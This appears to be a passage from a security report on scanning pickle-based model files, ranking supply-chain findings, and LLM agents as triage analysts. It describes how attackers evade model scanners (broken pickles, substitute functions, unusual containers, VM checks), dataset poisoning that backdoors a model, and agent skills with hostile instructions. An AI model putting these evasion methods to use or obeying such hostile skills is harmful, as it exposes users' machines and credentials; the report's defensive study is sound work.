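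Ali and Case examined each of ModelShield's 37 misses and found that in 23 the payload ran but did nothing harmful. Sixteen of these files only printed text, four wrote harmless files, and the other three did things like start a debugger. Four more payloads were broken or needed a file that wasn't there, and one file had no payload. Of the remaining nine, five needed Python packages that the test machine lacked and four needed Windows.

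Digregorio and colleagues relabelled 21 files in the same collection as benign, 18 of which only printed a message. RE-MOAT missed 21 files under the old labels and made no errors under the new ones. But the new labels increased false alarms for tools that judge a file by its functions, from 52 to 73 for PickleBall and from 16 to 35 for ModelScan.

Both ways of labelling are reasonable, but for different purposes. The original labels suit a decision about whether to load a file, because the shop should keep even harmless demonstrations out of production. For cleanup afterwards, the new labels are more suitable, since the shop doesn't need to replace its passwords or rebuild the machine because of a file that only printed "hello". A hub might label such files as demonstrations, so that users would know to avoid them but wouldn't think they had been attacked.

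Separating the two groups is more useful for comparing tools. Without the harmless, broken and mislabelled files, 56 malicious files remain. ModelShield caught 47 of them (84%). It caught five more after Ali and Case installed the missing packages, raising its recall to 93%. The missing packages still matter because a victim may have a package that the scanner's machine lacks.

The same disagreement can arise inside a scanner, because changing its language model can in effect change what it counts as malicious. When Qin and colleagues replaced DITTO's language model with the smaller GPT-4.1-nano, DITTO missed 24 malicious files, all obvious demonstrations such as files that print a message.

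### Why Fickling's results disagree

Trail of Bits reported that Fickling caught 100% of malicious files and passed 99% of safe ones. Ali and Case found almost the reverse. Other researchers' results, including those in *ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026), span nearly the whole range.

| Test | Malicious files caught | Safe files flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Trail of Bits | 100% | 1% |
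| Ohayon and colleagues, own files | 57% | 14% |
| Digregorio and colleagues, original labels | 100% | 38% |
| Ohayon and colleagues, PickleBall's files | 88% | 43% |
| Pradhan and colleagues | 100% | 94% |
| Qin and colleagues | 99% | 99.5% |
| Ali and Case | 2% | 100% |

The choice of files is part of the explanation. Trail of Bits built its allowlist from 3,000 pickles in the most popular Hugging Face repositories. It then tested the allowlist on clean files from public Hugging Face repositories and on malicious files made by injecting payloads into those clean files. The clean test files were therefore much like the files used to build the allowlist, and may have included some of them.

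An allowlist is unusually likely to reject the benign files from Kellas and colleagues, who chose libraries that load pickles with their own model classes because PickleBall is meant for such libraries. PyTorch's weights-only mode, which also uses an allowlist, rejected 38% of these files. In a separate sample of 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickles, 15% contained at least one file that this mode would reject.

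Fickling also has more than one mode. Trail of Bits tested Fickling's machine-learning allowlist, which a developer can enable with one line of code. Qin and colleagues attribute the 99.5% figure to a default list that permits only a few built-in types, such as sets. Pradhan and colleagues used Fickling's general analysis function, which may explain why their result is similar.

The result from Ali and Case is the hardest to explain. They report that Fickling couldn't read PyTorch archives and crashed on some instructions. These failures could explain why it missed 82 malicious files, but not why it flagged all 252 benign ones, many of which were also PyTorch files. The figures probably reflect how the test scored crashes more than how well the allowlist works. A team that wants to use Fickling should test it in the mode the team plans to use, on models like its own.

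### How attackers get past scanners

Attackers can download the public scanners and keep changing a malicious file until none of them flags it. In early 2025, the security company ReversingLabs reported an attack it called nullifAI, involving two model repositories on Hugging Face. Their pickle files had a payload near the beginning and were broken after it. Python runs a pickle's instructions as it reads them, so the payload ran before Python reached the broken part and stopped. A scanner that requires a valid file may stop with an error and report nothing.

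Ohayon and colleagues later tested five real malicious files, four of them from nullifAI. PickleScan and ModelScan each caught four of the five, so their developers had probably adapted to the nullifAI trick by then.

Liu, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Hide and Seek*, searched systematically for such gaps and tried them on four scanners.

| Kind of evasion | How it works | Found | Result |
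|---|---|---|---|
| Substitute functions | A function that isn't on the blocklist does the same job as one that is | 133 | 89% got past the best scanner |
| Unusual containers | The framework can open an archive or compressed file that the scanner can't | 22 | 19 got past every scanner |
| Broken files | An error stops the scanner but not the payload | 9 | 7 got past every scanner |

A program that combined code analysis with a language model found the substitute functions, so attackers can probably find new ones faster than people can add them to a blocklist. Containers are a different problem, because a scanner has to copy the way every framework opens its files. DITTO avoids this by letting the framework find the pickle, then taking over before any of the pickle's instructions run.

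Developers have closed some of these gaps. In 2026, Ali and Case tested 15 variants with substitute functions, and PickleScan detected 11 of them. But no static scanner (one that doesn't run the file) detected more than five of another ten variants, which mostly used different containers. ModelShield detected all 25, along with four attacks that misused TensorFlow's own operations. The test suited ModelShield well because the variants changed only how the payload was delivered, and the payload always did something ModelShield could detect.

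Pradhan and colleagues attacked the lists in a different way. Their malicious models rely on code outside the pickle, which the victim has to install or download first. The code can be a little-known public package, a file that comes with the model, or a malicious replacement for a module that scanners treat as safe. The researchers made 1,000 models of each kind and ran five tools on all 3,000.

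PickleScan and ModelScan caught none of the attacks. PyTorch's weights-only mode stopped every model of the first two kinds but only 39 of the 1,000 that used a replaced module. The tools missed 48.5% of the attacks on average, but that average includes both scanners that caught nothing and Fickling, which caught every attack but also flagged 2,834 of 3,000 benign models.

In the replaced-module attack, the model file adds little risk, because a victim who installs the attacker's package has already given the attacker a chance to run code. But scanning only the model is not enough if users are also instructed to install other packages. The shop should scan those packages too, and treat an unfamiliar one as a reason to reject the model.

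Payloads can also evade runtime tools by waiting until the test ends, acting only on a particular input or checking whether they are running in a virtual machine. When Pradhan and colleagues combined the virtual machine check with a replaced module, only one of ten scanners flagged the model. Digregorio and colleagues knew of no published model that used such tricks, but attackers have had little reason to use them while most hubs rely on static scanners.

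### What a flag is worth

In a test collection like the one above, a quarter of the files are malicious, but the share on a hub is tiny, so a flagged file there is less likely to be malicious. Ali and Case ran the four static scanners on 10,000 models from their hub scan. The scanners flagged 565, and a manual check confirmed eight as malicious. At that precision of 1.4%, an analyst would open about 70 flagged files to find one malicious file.

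ModelShield found five of the eight. Of the three it missed, two crashed the framework before the payload could run, and one read a sensitive file but did nothing with it. Because the sample is so small, this result is compatible with a true recall anywhere from about 25% to 90%. There may also have been malicious models that none of the tools flagged.

Precision depends on three quantities. If b is the base rate, r the recall and f the share of harmless models that a scanner flags by mistake, then

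precision = rb / (rb + f(1 − b))

In the full scan of 105,000 Hugging Face models, ModelShield found 41 malicious ones. Suppose those were the only malicious models, and another scanner catches all of them but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would raise 1,050 false alarms, for a precision of 41 / 1,091, or 3.8%. At ten minutes per alarm, an analyst would spend more than four working weeks on harmless models. The next table repeats the calculation for other rates.

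| Harmless models flagged | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6% (the four static scanners together, on the 10,000 models) | 5,851 | 0.7% |
| 1% | 1,050 | 3.8% |
| 0.7% (DITTO on its own benchmark) | 735 | 5.3% |
| 0.1% | 105 | 28% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 80% |

Most published tests are too small to distinguish between these rows. ModelShield raised no false alarms on 252 benign files, but a scanner with a true false-alarm rate of 1% would do the same about 8% of the time. The evidence for RE-MOAT is much stronger. It flagged 23 of 77,974 files from Hugging Face, and Digregorio and colleagues confirmed by hand that all 23 were malicious. A scanner with a true false-alarm rate above about 0.004% would be unlikely to produce that result. But we can learn little about recall from the scan, because nobody checked the files that RE-MOAT passed.

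### What scans of whole hubs have found

Several groups have now scanned large parts of Hugging Face. The table includes MalHug, a static analysis from 2024 that Ali and Case describe.

| Scan | Models or files | Malicious | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MalHug | over 705,000 | 91 | 1 in 7,700 |
| RE-MOAT, repositories last updated in 2025 | 77,974 | 23 | 1 in 3,400 |
| ModelShield, uploads from 25 March to 5 May 2026 | 105,000 | 41 | 1 in 2,600 |
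| ModelShield, continued to 19 August 2026 | 224,164 | 105 | 1 in 2,100 |

The tools and samples differ, so the rising rates down the table don't prove that attacks are becoming more common. For example, RE-MOAT monitored models only while they loaded, so it could miss models that act only when somebody uses them, as 19 of the 41 malicious models that ModelShield found did. RE-MOAT's scan also left out about 11,000 files that needed extra packages.

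ModelShield found nothing malicious among 30,000 models on ModelScope, a Chinese hub, and 10,000 on Kaggle. At Hugging Face's rate, it would have found about 16. This may be because attackers prefer the largest hub, but researchers who upload demonstrations prefer it too. Ali and Case describe only two of the first 41 models and two of the next 105 as real-world malware. If the others were mostly tests, genuine attacks made up about one in 80,000 of the models scanned, and the precision figures above overstate how often a flagged model is a genuine attack.

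One of these four was the fake Qwen2 model. Another posed as an adapter and sent details about the machine to an outside server. The other two appeared during the longer scan. ModelShield caught one three hours after upload. It caught the other within an hour, but by then it had already been downloaded 126 times, so there is little time to stop an attack.

PickleScan's recall fell from 94% on the older test files to 56% on the 41 models, and ModelScan's fell from 89% to 29%. ModelAudit's fell only from 98% to 93%, and Fickling's rose from 2% to 80% because it could read every plain pickle among the 41. The comparison is unfair to all four scanners because ModelShield had selected the 41 models, so any malicious model it missed is absent. But the two large drops fit the suspicion that blocklists work best on attacks their developers have already seen.

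Qin and colleagues collected Hugging Face's labels for 8,859 popular pickle-based files, of which 5,840 were "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe". They inspected the 21 "unsafe" files and found that all were benign. Most were YOLO models that used `getattr` just as the shop's image model does. Popular models are less likely than most to be malicious, so the "unsafe" label is probably more accurate for new uploads from unknown accounts.

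### Combining the designs

A hub can run a fast static scanner on everything and slower tools only on what the scanner flags. ModelShield takes about 18 seconds per model on average, so one copy could process the 565 flagged models in under three hours. Running it on all 3.2 million models on Hugging Face would take one copy nearly two years, or 22 copies about a month. But if the slower tool runs only on flagged models, it never examines malicious models that the static scanners miss.

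If the hub had cleared every flagged model that ModelShield, the slower tool, passed, it would have removed 557 false alarms but also released three of the eight malicious models. It would be safer to block the models ModelShield catches and send the other flagged models to a tool like DITTO, which can find a payload that didn't run. Nobody has yet tested this combination on a whole hub.

The shop has an easier task because it needs only one image model and can risk rejecting a harmless one, so an allowlist suits it better than a blocklist. It can try PyTorch's weights-only mode first, then PickleBall if the model comes from a library that PickleBall can analyse. If both reject the file, the shop can look for another model or have someone read the pickle's instructions. It should run any trace on an isolated machine with the same operating system and packages as its server, because a payload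 may need them to run. Even then, a pickle scanner doesn't check the Python files in the repository or the packages listed in the model card's installation instructions.

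## Ranking findings by exploitability, exposure and loss

An organization that regularly scans its components will have more findings than its analysts can investigate, so it must decide which to handle first. The usual ranking systems cover vulnerabilities that have CVEs, so they work for a flaw in a loader, but a malicious model or a poisoned dataset normally has no CVE.

### More findings than fixes

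VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, had counted 100,222 CVEs for 2026 by 13 November, according to Cornelißen's *100.000 CVEs* (2026). The tracking site CVE.ICU listed 97,664 a day later, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to people using AI to search for flaws. In June, FIRST, an international association of security response teams, expected about 66,000 for the whole year (Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026)).

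Attackers exploit few of these flaws, about 1.4% by VulnCheck's count. Garrity's *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (2026) explains that VulnCheck divides the number of vulnerabilities it newly learned were exploited, whatever their age, by the number of CVEs published in the same period. The result isn't the chance that attackers will exploit a new CVE, because exploitation often starts months or years after publication.

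If the total number of flaws grows and the share exploited stays steady, the number exploited also grows. VulnCheck added 495 flaws to its list of exploited vulnerabilities in the first half of the year, and Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (2026) gives a figure of 1,363 by mid-November. If both figures count the same thing, the pace rose from about 80 a month to about 190. In July, Business Standard's *AI tools uncover record software flaws in tech sector, shows database* (2026) still reported no increase in the US government's list. By the end of September, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concluded that AI was measurably changing the pace of both exploitation and discovery.

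Teams now get less help with ranking from the US National Vulnerability Database, which used to add severity scores and lists of affected products to every CVE. Since 15 April 2026, NIST, the standards agency that runs the database, has done this routinely only for priority cases (NIST, 2026). These are vulnerabilities that the US cybersecurity agency CISA knows attackers have exploited, those in software that the federal government uses, and those in software that a 2021 executive order defines as critical (The Hacker News, 2026). NIST also set aside its backlog from before March 2026. It processed nearly 42,000 CVEs in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but submissions had grown by 263% since 2020.

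The missing product lists may matter more to the shop than the missing scores, because many scanners use these lists to match a CVE to an installed program and can overlook a CVE without one. An open-source loader used mostly by AI developers could easily fall outside all three groups. The organisation that assigned the CVE may have supplied the details, and databases such as OSV list affected package versions independently, so the shop should check more than one source.

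Fixes have not kept up with findings. In April 2026, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which uses its Mythos model to search important software for flaws. By 2 November it had 37,966 findings. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 that Anthropic's public ledger marks as fixed. Another 4,866 had gone to maintainers but were not marked as fixed, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026).

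VulnCheck's count of 217 fixed flaws is probably too low. Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that Anthropic's dashboard shows 629 findings for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they answered the report. That would be about one in eight of the flaws reported to them, compared with one in 23 on VulnCheck's count, so most are still open on either count.

The severity labels on these reports gave maintainers little help in choosing which to read first, because about nine in ten findings were rated high or critical. In an evaluation that VulnCheck cites, Claude gave those ratings to 91.5% of its findings, while the maintainers gave them to 51.3%. The maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, rejected 19 of 34 published reports, confirmed six as low severity and had yet to assess nine.

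### What the five standards measure

**CVSS**, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, rates a flaw's severity from 0 to 10, based on how an attacker reaches it, how difficult the attack is and how much damage the attack does to confidentiality, integrity and availability. According to FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* specification, the base score is calculated using worst-case assumptions about the threat and the environment. Unless an organisation replaces those assumptions with facts about its own systems, a flaw gets the same score on an isolated test machine as on a server full of customer records. NIST's *Vulnerability Metrics* page states that CVSS "is not a measure of risk".

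**EPSS**, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, estimates the probability that someone will exploit a published CVE within the next 30 days. According to the SANS Internet Storm Center, it is a machine-learning model that updates daily and uses about 1,400 input signals, including public exploit code and threat reports. EPSS can considerably shorten the queue of vulnerabilities to fix. By comparison, a rule to fix everything with a CVSS score of 7 or more can cover over half of all CVEs, according to the press release for EPSS's fifth version, *Latest version of the industry’s leading exploitation prediction model*. Because EPSS estimates the probability of exploitation anywhere in the world, a high score doesn't mean that anyone can reach a particular organization's copy.

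The Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue is CISA's list of CVEs that attackers have already used. An entry is strong evidence of exploitation, but the list is incomplete, so a CVE's absence is only weak evidence of safety. VulnCheck runs real, vulnerable machines as decoys, and in the first half of 2026 these recorded attacks that used 61 of the newly exploited vulnerabilities. CISA had listed only 12 of the 61, Garrity reports. VulnCheck's own list included 28 flaws in AI products. Attackers had used two flaws in LangFlow, a tool for building AI workflows, to steal credentials and install cryptocurrency miners, and neither was in CISA's catalogue.

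SSVC (Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization) uses a decision tree instead of a numerical score. The analyst answers questions about exploitation, automation, technical impact and the importance of the affected system, and the answers determine which action to take. CISA's version has four outcomes, from "track" to "act".

In June 2026, CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) made a similar decision tree binding on US federal agencies. It sorts vulnerabilities into 16 combinations of four factors: whether the vulnerable machine is publicly exposed, whether the CVE is in the KEV catalogue, whether an attacker can automate every step, and whether the attack gives total or partial control. Deadlines range from three to 60 days, and some low-risk flaws can wait for the next major upgrade, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates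 Based on Risk*. Automox, which sells patching software, notes that agencies no longer have to use CVSS to set priorities.

**VEX** (Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange) is a format in which a supplier states whether a known vulnerability affects its product. Suppose a supplier's chatbot includes an old, vulnerable version of llama-cpp-python but uses only a template that the supplier wrote. The supplier can declare the chatbot "not affected" and give the reason, and customers' scanners can then drop the finding. The declaration is no longer true for a customer who loads other models.

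### Where the standards stop working

The five standards give very different results for AI components. The table applies them to an inference server (the program that runs a model and answers requests) with a published flaw, a model whose pickle file steals passwords, a dataset with a few hundred poisoned documents, and an agent skill with hostile instructions.

| Standard | Flawed inference server | Malicious model | Poisoned dataset | Hostile skill |
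|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS | Works | No published score; a homemade one would be high for any such file | No clear meaning before training | No published score; severity depends on the agent's permissions |
| EPSS | Works | Undefined without a CVE | Undefined without a CVE | Undefined without a CVE |
| KEV | Works if CISA knows of an attack | Cannot list it without a CVE | Cannot list it without a CVE | Cannot list it without a CVE |
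| SSVC | Works | Usable by hand | Technical impact is unclear | Usable by hand |
| VEX | Works | Could state that the loader blocks the payload, under some other identifier | Needs a statement for each model trained on the data | Could state that the agent lacks the necessary permissions, under some other identifier |

Findings without a CVE identifier cause a problem in software that combines several scores. EPSS covers only vulnerabilities that have a CVE, so other findings have no EPSS score. A dashboard that fills the gap with zero will put a confirmed password stealer at the bottom of the list. CISA publishes answers to three of its four questions for every CVE, but a team has to answer them itself for a malicious skill. OSV assigns identifiers to malicious packages, as it did for postmark-mcp, but EPSS and the KEV catalogue don't use them.

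Assigning a CVE to every malicious model would not be enough to rank them. CVSS measures how hard a flaw is to exploit, but whoever built a malicious model has already done the difficult part, so most models that run commands when loaded would get much the same high score. The useful differences are in the victim's system, such as whether its loader blocks the payload and which passwords the process can read.

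Poisoned data fits the standards least well. A dataset that teaches a model to approve certain refunds gives the attacker no control over any machine, so CISA's question about partial or total control has no good answer. The loss occurs only if the shop trains on the data, deploys the model and receives a message with the trigger.

### Would AIVEX help?

Devashri Datta, an independent researcher, has proposed an extension called AIVEX. SecurityWeek's *Meet AIVEX, a New Triage Model* illustrates the need for it by comparing a flaw in a back-office dashboard, with a CVSS score of 9.8, to a flaw with a score of 5.2 in the sensors of a delivery robot that works in a public warehouse. Sorting by CVSS puts the dashboard flaw first, even though the robot could injure someone.

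Datta would add four kinds of information to each finding:

- whether the component has a safety-critical function;
- which stage of the AI lifecycle the flaw affects, such as training or use;
- what would happen in the real world if someone exploited it;
- how the particular deployment changes the chance of exploitation.

AIVEX would store this, along with a model's provenance, as extra machine-readable fields in the VEX format of CycloneDX, a standard for software inventories. The output would be a decision such as "remediate now", "defer" or "monitor".

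The lifecycle field is the most useful addition for AI components. It would let the shop record that a dataset causes damage through training, and that the resulting loss appears later in another component. The robot example is a weaker argument for a new standard, because CVSS 4.0 already lets an organisation record a danger to people.

AIVEX still starts from a statement about a vulnerability, so somebody has to give the malicious model or dataset an identifier first. CycloneDX accepts identifiers other than CVEs, but two organisations may give the same model different ones. Analysts, whose time is already the scarcest resource, also have to fill in the new fields by hand. Datta told SecurityWeek that two vendors were adopting the scheme for adding context and that the CycloneDX working group was considering the extension. The article reports no test of whether the resulting order prevents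 more harm or whether two analysts would fill in the fields the same way. The shop could record the same four facts in its own ticket system without waiting for a standard.

### What an AI bill of materials leaves out

Ranking also depends on knowing which components the organisation has. The two main inventory formats are SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, and CycloneDX, from the security foundation OWASP. Both were first used to list software packages and now also cover models and datasets. SPDX can record that a model was trained on a particular dataset, and CycloneDX can include a model card with the model's purpose, training data and known limitations. If someone reports that a dataset is poisoned, software can search the inventories for every model trained on it.

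A bill of materials contains only what its author knows and discloses. A publisher who fine-tunes a model on undisclosed data will leave the dataset out, and people who make quantized copies rarely record exactly how they made them. A remote tool server can change the day after an organization lists it. The small programs that employees now get AI assistants to write may have no bill at all, and Help Net Security notes that flaws in these programs never reach a CVE registry.

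Even a complete list of components doesn't usually show how a program uses them. Two companies can have identical model files, but one loads the safetensors file on an isolated machine and the other loads the pickle file with every safeguard off. The difference may be a single option in a line of code. To judge reachability, an analyst needs that line, the installed version of the loader and the permissions of the account that runs the loader.

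### Flagged models in other people's code

*Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, October 2026) traced 16,977 Hugging Face models that the security company Protect AI had flagged in its public database. The Adelaide University researchers, who also did the study of developers' complaints described at the start, searched GitHub for each model's name. They found 3,757 of the models (22.1%) in at least one project, with 21,313 references in 5,040 repositories.

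The most common one, with 976 references, was a tiny model that Hugging Face made for automated tests. Among models with a real use, the leader was lxyuan/distilbert-student, which judges whether a text expresses a positive or negative opinion. It had over 655,000 downloads and a flag for code that could run when its pickle is loaded. Nguyen and colleagues followed it into several other places:

- 449 GitHub repositories, with 594 references between them;
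- 24 models that others had fine-tuned from it, only four of which had switched to safetensors;
- 82 applications hosted on Hugging Face;
- production container images (ready-to-run packages of software) from five repositories.

These places don't show the warning from the original model's page, so a company that installs one of the container images may never see it.

A reference is still a long way from an attack. GitHub's search returns any file that contains the name, and a program may only pass the name to a remote service that runs the model elsewhere. When the researchers limited themselves to Python files that weren't tests, 1,156 files in 817 repositories remained. They turned each file into a graph of how data and decisions flow through the program, then used software to find structures that recurred around the model's name. The 195 patterns that remained after removing duplicates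 fell into four groups:

| Pattern | What the code does |
|---|---|
| Direct usage | Passes the model's name straight to a function that downloads or loads it |
| Local propagation | Stores the name or the downloaded file's path in a variable, then loads the model |
| Method propagation | Sends the name through a function of the project's own before loading |
| Condition-guarded propagation | Loads the model only if some condition holds, such as the absence of a saved copy |

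None of the recurring patterns included a check of a hash, a signature or the publisher's identity. The conditions in the last group determined which model to load or whether to download it, and had nothing to do with security. The method looks for common structures, so it would probably miss verification done by only one project in a hundred. The finding is therefore that verification is rare, and Nguyen and colleagues caution that it may not be entirely absent.

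The researchers then checked whether the code loaded each flagged model in a way that could trigger its particular danger. They found 554 relevant places in the frameworks they examined and judged that 553 lacked the matching safeguard or disabled it. Developers had set `trust_remote_code=True` in 48 places.

That result probably overstates the danger on up-to-date machines. The researchers counted loading calls as unsafe if the code didn't mention weights-only mode (in PyTorch) or safe mode (in Keras), but both modes are now on by default. The same call can therefore be dangerous on an old installation and fairly safe on a new one, and the source code alone may not show which version a company runs. Some of the flags are probably also false alarms, like the "unsafe" labels Hugging Face put on harmless YOLO models.

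If the shop found distilbert-student in its inventory, it could quickly check which program loads the model and whether that program reads the pickle or a safetensors copy. If it reads the pickle, the shop would next check the version and settings of PyTorch, then the passwords and networks that the program can reach. A reassuring answer at an early step makes the finding less urgent, and nobody has to decide whether the pickle is malicious.

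Nguyen and colleagues propose automating more of this tracing with machine-readable vulnerability records for models, to go with AI bills of materials. A hub could then pass a warning from a base model to the models and applications built on it. Inherited warnings would need checking, since a fine-tuned copy saved in safetensors doesn't inherit a pickle payload, though it may well inherit a backdoor.

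### A queue of five invented findings

A team can rank findings with and without CVEs on one scale if it estimates what each would cost. A simple formula is

priority = P(real) × P(reached) × damage / analyst hours

P(real) is the chance that the finding is correct. P(reached) is the chance that, if it is correct and nobody acts, the dangerous part does harm within the next 30 days. Multiplying these two probabilities by the loss from that harm gives the expected loss. Dividing the expected loss by the hours needed to settle the finding ranks quicker findings higher.

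Here is one morning's queue at the shop. The findings, CVSS scores and all other numbers in the table are invented.

| Finding | CVSS | P(real) | P(reached) | Damage | Expected loss | Hours | Loss per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Flawed inference server on an isolated test machine | 9.8 | 0.95 | 0.02 | $50,000 | $950 | 4 | $238 |
| B. Flawed loader on the production server | 6.5 | 0.90 | 0.10 | $400,000 | $36,000 | 6 | $6,000 |
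| C. Possibly hostile skill on the staff assistant | None | 0.20 | 0.50 | $300,000 | $30,000 | 2 | $15,000 |
| D. Image model flagged for using `getattr` | None | 0.01 | 0.90 | $400,000 | $3,600 | 3 | $1,200 |
| E. Possibly poisoned batch of support conversations | None | 0.05 | 0.40 | $250,000 | $5,000 | 40 | $125 |

The formula gives the order C, B, D, A, E. CVSS ranks A first and B second, and doesn't cover the other three. In eight hours, an analyst who follows the formula can resolve C and B, which together account for $66,000 of expected loss. An analyst who follows CVSS spends four of those hours on A, which removes $950 of expected loss, and runs out of time before finishing B.

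The 0.20 for the skill is the least certain number. It is close to the 21% of skills that Liu and colleagues confirmed among those that had misbehaved in a test run. A flag from a sensitive scanner alone would be much less likely to be real. In the marketplace imagined earlier, only about 0.7% of Sentry's flags would be right. At that rate, the skill's expected loss drops to $1,050, or $525 an hour, and the skill falls to third place behind B and D.

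The analyst only needs to know whether P(real) is above 8% to choose between C and B, because the skill stays ahead of the loader above that threshold. Reading the skill's instructions for ten minutes may well settle this. If they include a direction to hide a step from the user, the probability is much higher than 8%.

The hours also depend on what the team plans to do. Finding E ranks last because a full trial training run would take a week of work, but the shop could instead set the batch aside in half an hour and train on the rest of its data. That would avoid the same $5,000 loss, or $10,000 per hour of work, and move E up to second place. It is therefore better to rank possible actions than findings, and to include the cost of any lost function, in this case from training the model on fewer conversations.

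EPSS can help estimate P(reached) for A and B, but the shop has to adjust it for its own exposure. For the other findings, the probabilities come from scanner tests, a few facts about the system and guesswork. The formula also treats a 1% chance of losing $1 million the same as a certain loss of $10,000, although the first could put a small shop out of business. A sensible team would separately handle any finding that threatens the shop's survival, whatever its expected loss.

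### Choosing a response

A high rank doesn't determine the remedy. The shop has seven main options, and it will often need several of them together.

| Action | When it fits | What it leaves undone |
|---|---|---|
| Block | Nobody has installed the component yet | Copies already in use |
| Isolate | The component is suspect and someone is investigating | Data that has already left |
| Replace | The component is malicious or has no fix | Anything it changed or stole while it ran |
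| Patch | The component has a vulnerability and a fixed version exists | An intruder who got in before the patch |
| Rotate credentials | A hostile program could have read passwords or keys | The hostile program itself |
| Retrain | A model learned from poisoned data or a backdoored base | Decisions the model has already made |
| Accept | The expected loss is smaller than the cost of acting | The danger itself |

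If a hostile component has already run, patching or rebuilding can destroy the evidence of what it did, so the order of the response matters. According to Inside Privacy's summary of guidance for the most urgent vulnerabilities, CISA tells agencies to determine the scope within two hours and to collect the contents of memory, which are lost when a computer loses power, before patching. Containment starts within 6 to 24 hours, and a written report on what happened is due after 48 to 72 hours.

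If the skill in finding C turned out to be a password stealer, the shop could follow the same sequence. It would disconnect the affected computer but leave it switched on, and copy its memory and logs. It would then use a different computer to change every password and key the assistant could reach, because a stealer that is still running could capture the new ones. If it missed any, the attackers might get back in, as they did at Trivy. Finally, it would rebuild the affected computer and search for the skill's hash everywhere else.

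For finding B, the shop should install the fixed loader and check the server's logs for signs of an earlier attack. If it had already trained a model on the batch in finding E and the poisoning was confirmed, it should retrain from the clean base model without that batch, because further training of the poisoned model might not remove the backdoor. The shop would also have to withdraw any adapters or quantized copies made from the poisoned model and review the refunds it had approved.

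Finding A is a good candidate for acceptance. The shop can leave the test machine alone until its next rebuild, much as CISA's directive lets agencies postpone some low-risk fixes until a major upgrade. The shop should record who made the decision, why, and what conditions would reopen it. The 9.8 score is tolerable only because the machine is isolated and holds nothing valuable. If a developer connects it to the customer database, even for an afternoon's test, both P(reached) and the potential damage change, and the flaw needs a patch before the test begins.

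## Language models as triage analysts

The ranking formula divides by analyst hours, so a much cheaper analyst would reorder the whole queue. A language-model agent is the obvious candidate because it can read both code and prose and use tools. In one experiment below, investigations cost an average of 15 cents each.

### How an agent investigates a finding

*LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reviews 100 papers on security agents. The review defines an agent as a system that repeatedly looks at what it has, chooses an action such as opening a file or running a tool, and uses the result to decide what to do next.

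*Sifting the Noise* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) describes an agent that checked a warning about SQL injection, a flaw that lets a site's visitors insert commands into a database query. The commands would supposedly arrive in a cookie, a piece of text that the browser sends to the site.

1. The agent gathered the evidence by reading the warning and the flagged program.
2. It formed a hypothesis. The cookie's text could reach the query only if a certain condition in the program was false.
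3. It ran a check. The condition was that (7 × 18) + 106 is greater than 200, and a line of Python gave 232, so the condition is always true.
4. It gave its verdict, a false alarm, and cited the condition and the sum.

Without tools, the same model had labelled the flaw real, on the assumption that the condition could be true or false. An agent could follow the same loop for the shop's flagged image model. It would read the pickle's instructions, hypothesize that `getattr` only fetches part of the detection layer, and check this against the library's source code.

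Language models can do several jobs in triage, and the consequences of a mistake differ between them. Dismissing false alarms saves the most time but is the most dangerous, because people rarely recheck findings the model has closed. If the model misjudges a finding's urgency, the finding stays in the queue, but a long enough delay has the same effect as dismissing it.

In ModelShield, a language model looks for new attack patterns that no existing rule describes, as part of an offline review. A person then confirms the results, which is worth the time because a bad pattern causes the same mistake on every scan.

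### What the experiments measured

Three studies tested dismissal. Xiong and Zhang gave agents warnings from four tools that search source code for flaws. In *Case-Level Verification in Scanner–LLM Cascades*, Sun, Yao and colleagues (2026) used language models to check findings from Burp Suite, a scanner that attacks a running website and examines its responses. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) had agents investigate alerts from a company network by searching its logs. A fourth study, *Agentic VM* (Arifin, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), was mainly about urgency.

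All four used ordinary software or network logs. None tested model files, datasets or agent skills.

| Study | What the system judged | Model | False alarms cleared | Real threats dismissed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiong and Zhang, best setup | Java test programs | Claude Sonnet 4 | 94% | 314 of 1,411 (22%) |
| Sun and colleagues, main setup | 91 findings on two practice websites | GLM-4 | 10 of 21 | 16 of 70 (23%) |
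| Tsegai and colleagues, five existing methods | 1,247 network alerts | GPT-4.1 | 93% or more | 40% to 70% of 225 |
| Tsegai and colleagues, their own method | The same alerts | GPT-4.1 | About 99% | 7 of 225 (3%) |
| Arifin and colleagues | 3,983 scanner findings on one application | GPT-4o mini | Not measured separately | Not measured separately |

Results vary widely by type of flaw, which the averages don't show. Xiong and Zhang's best agent dismissed fewer than 2.5% of real flaws in the main injection categories, where it could follow data through the program. But it dismissed 77% of real weak-cryptography flaws and 85% of real weak-hashing flaws, sometimes because it took them for poor practice rather than vulnerabilities. In the test by Sun and colleagues, the model cleared false alarms only for SQL injection. It dismissed 10 of the 12 false findings of that kind but also 13 of the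 18 real ones, so it hardly distinguished between them.

A high clearance rate can therefore mean that a model is also dismissing real flaws. On 50 warnings about real Java projects, GPT-5 in an agent program called OpenHands had the highest rate, clearing 93% of the false alarms. The published percentages imply that it also dismissed 12 of the 18 real flaws it judged. DeepSeek in the same program dismissed no real flaws but cleared only 39% of the false alarms.

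### Why more steps don't always help

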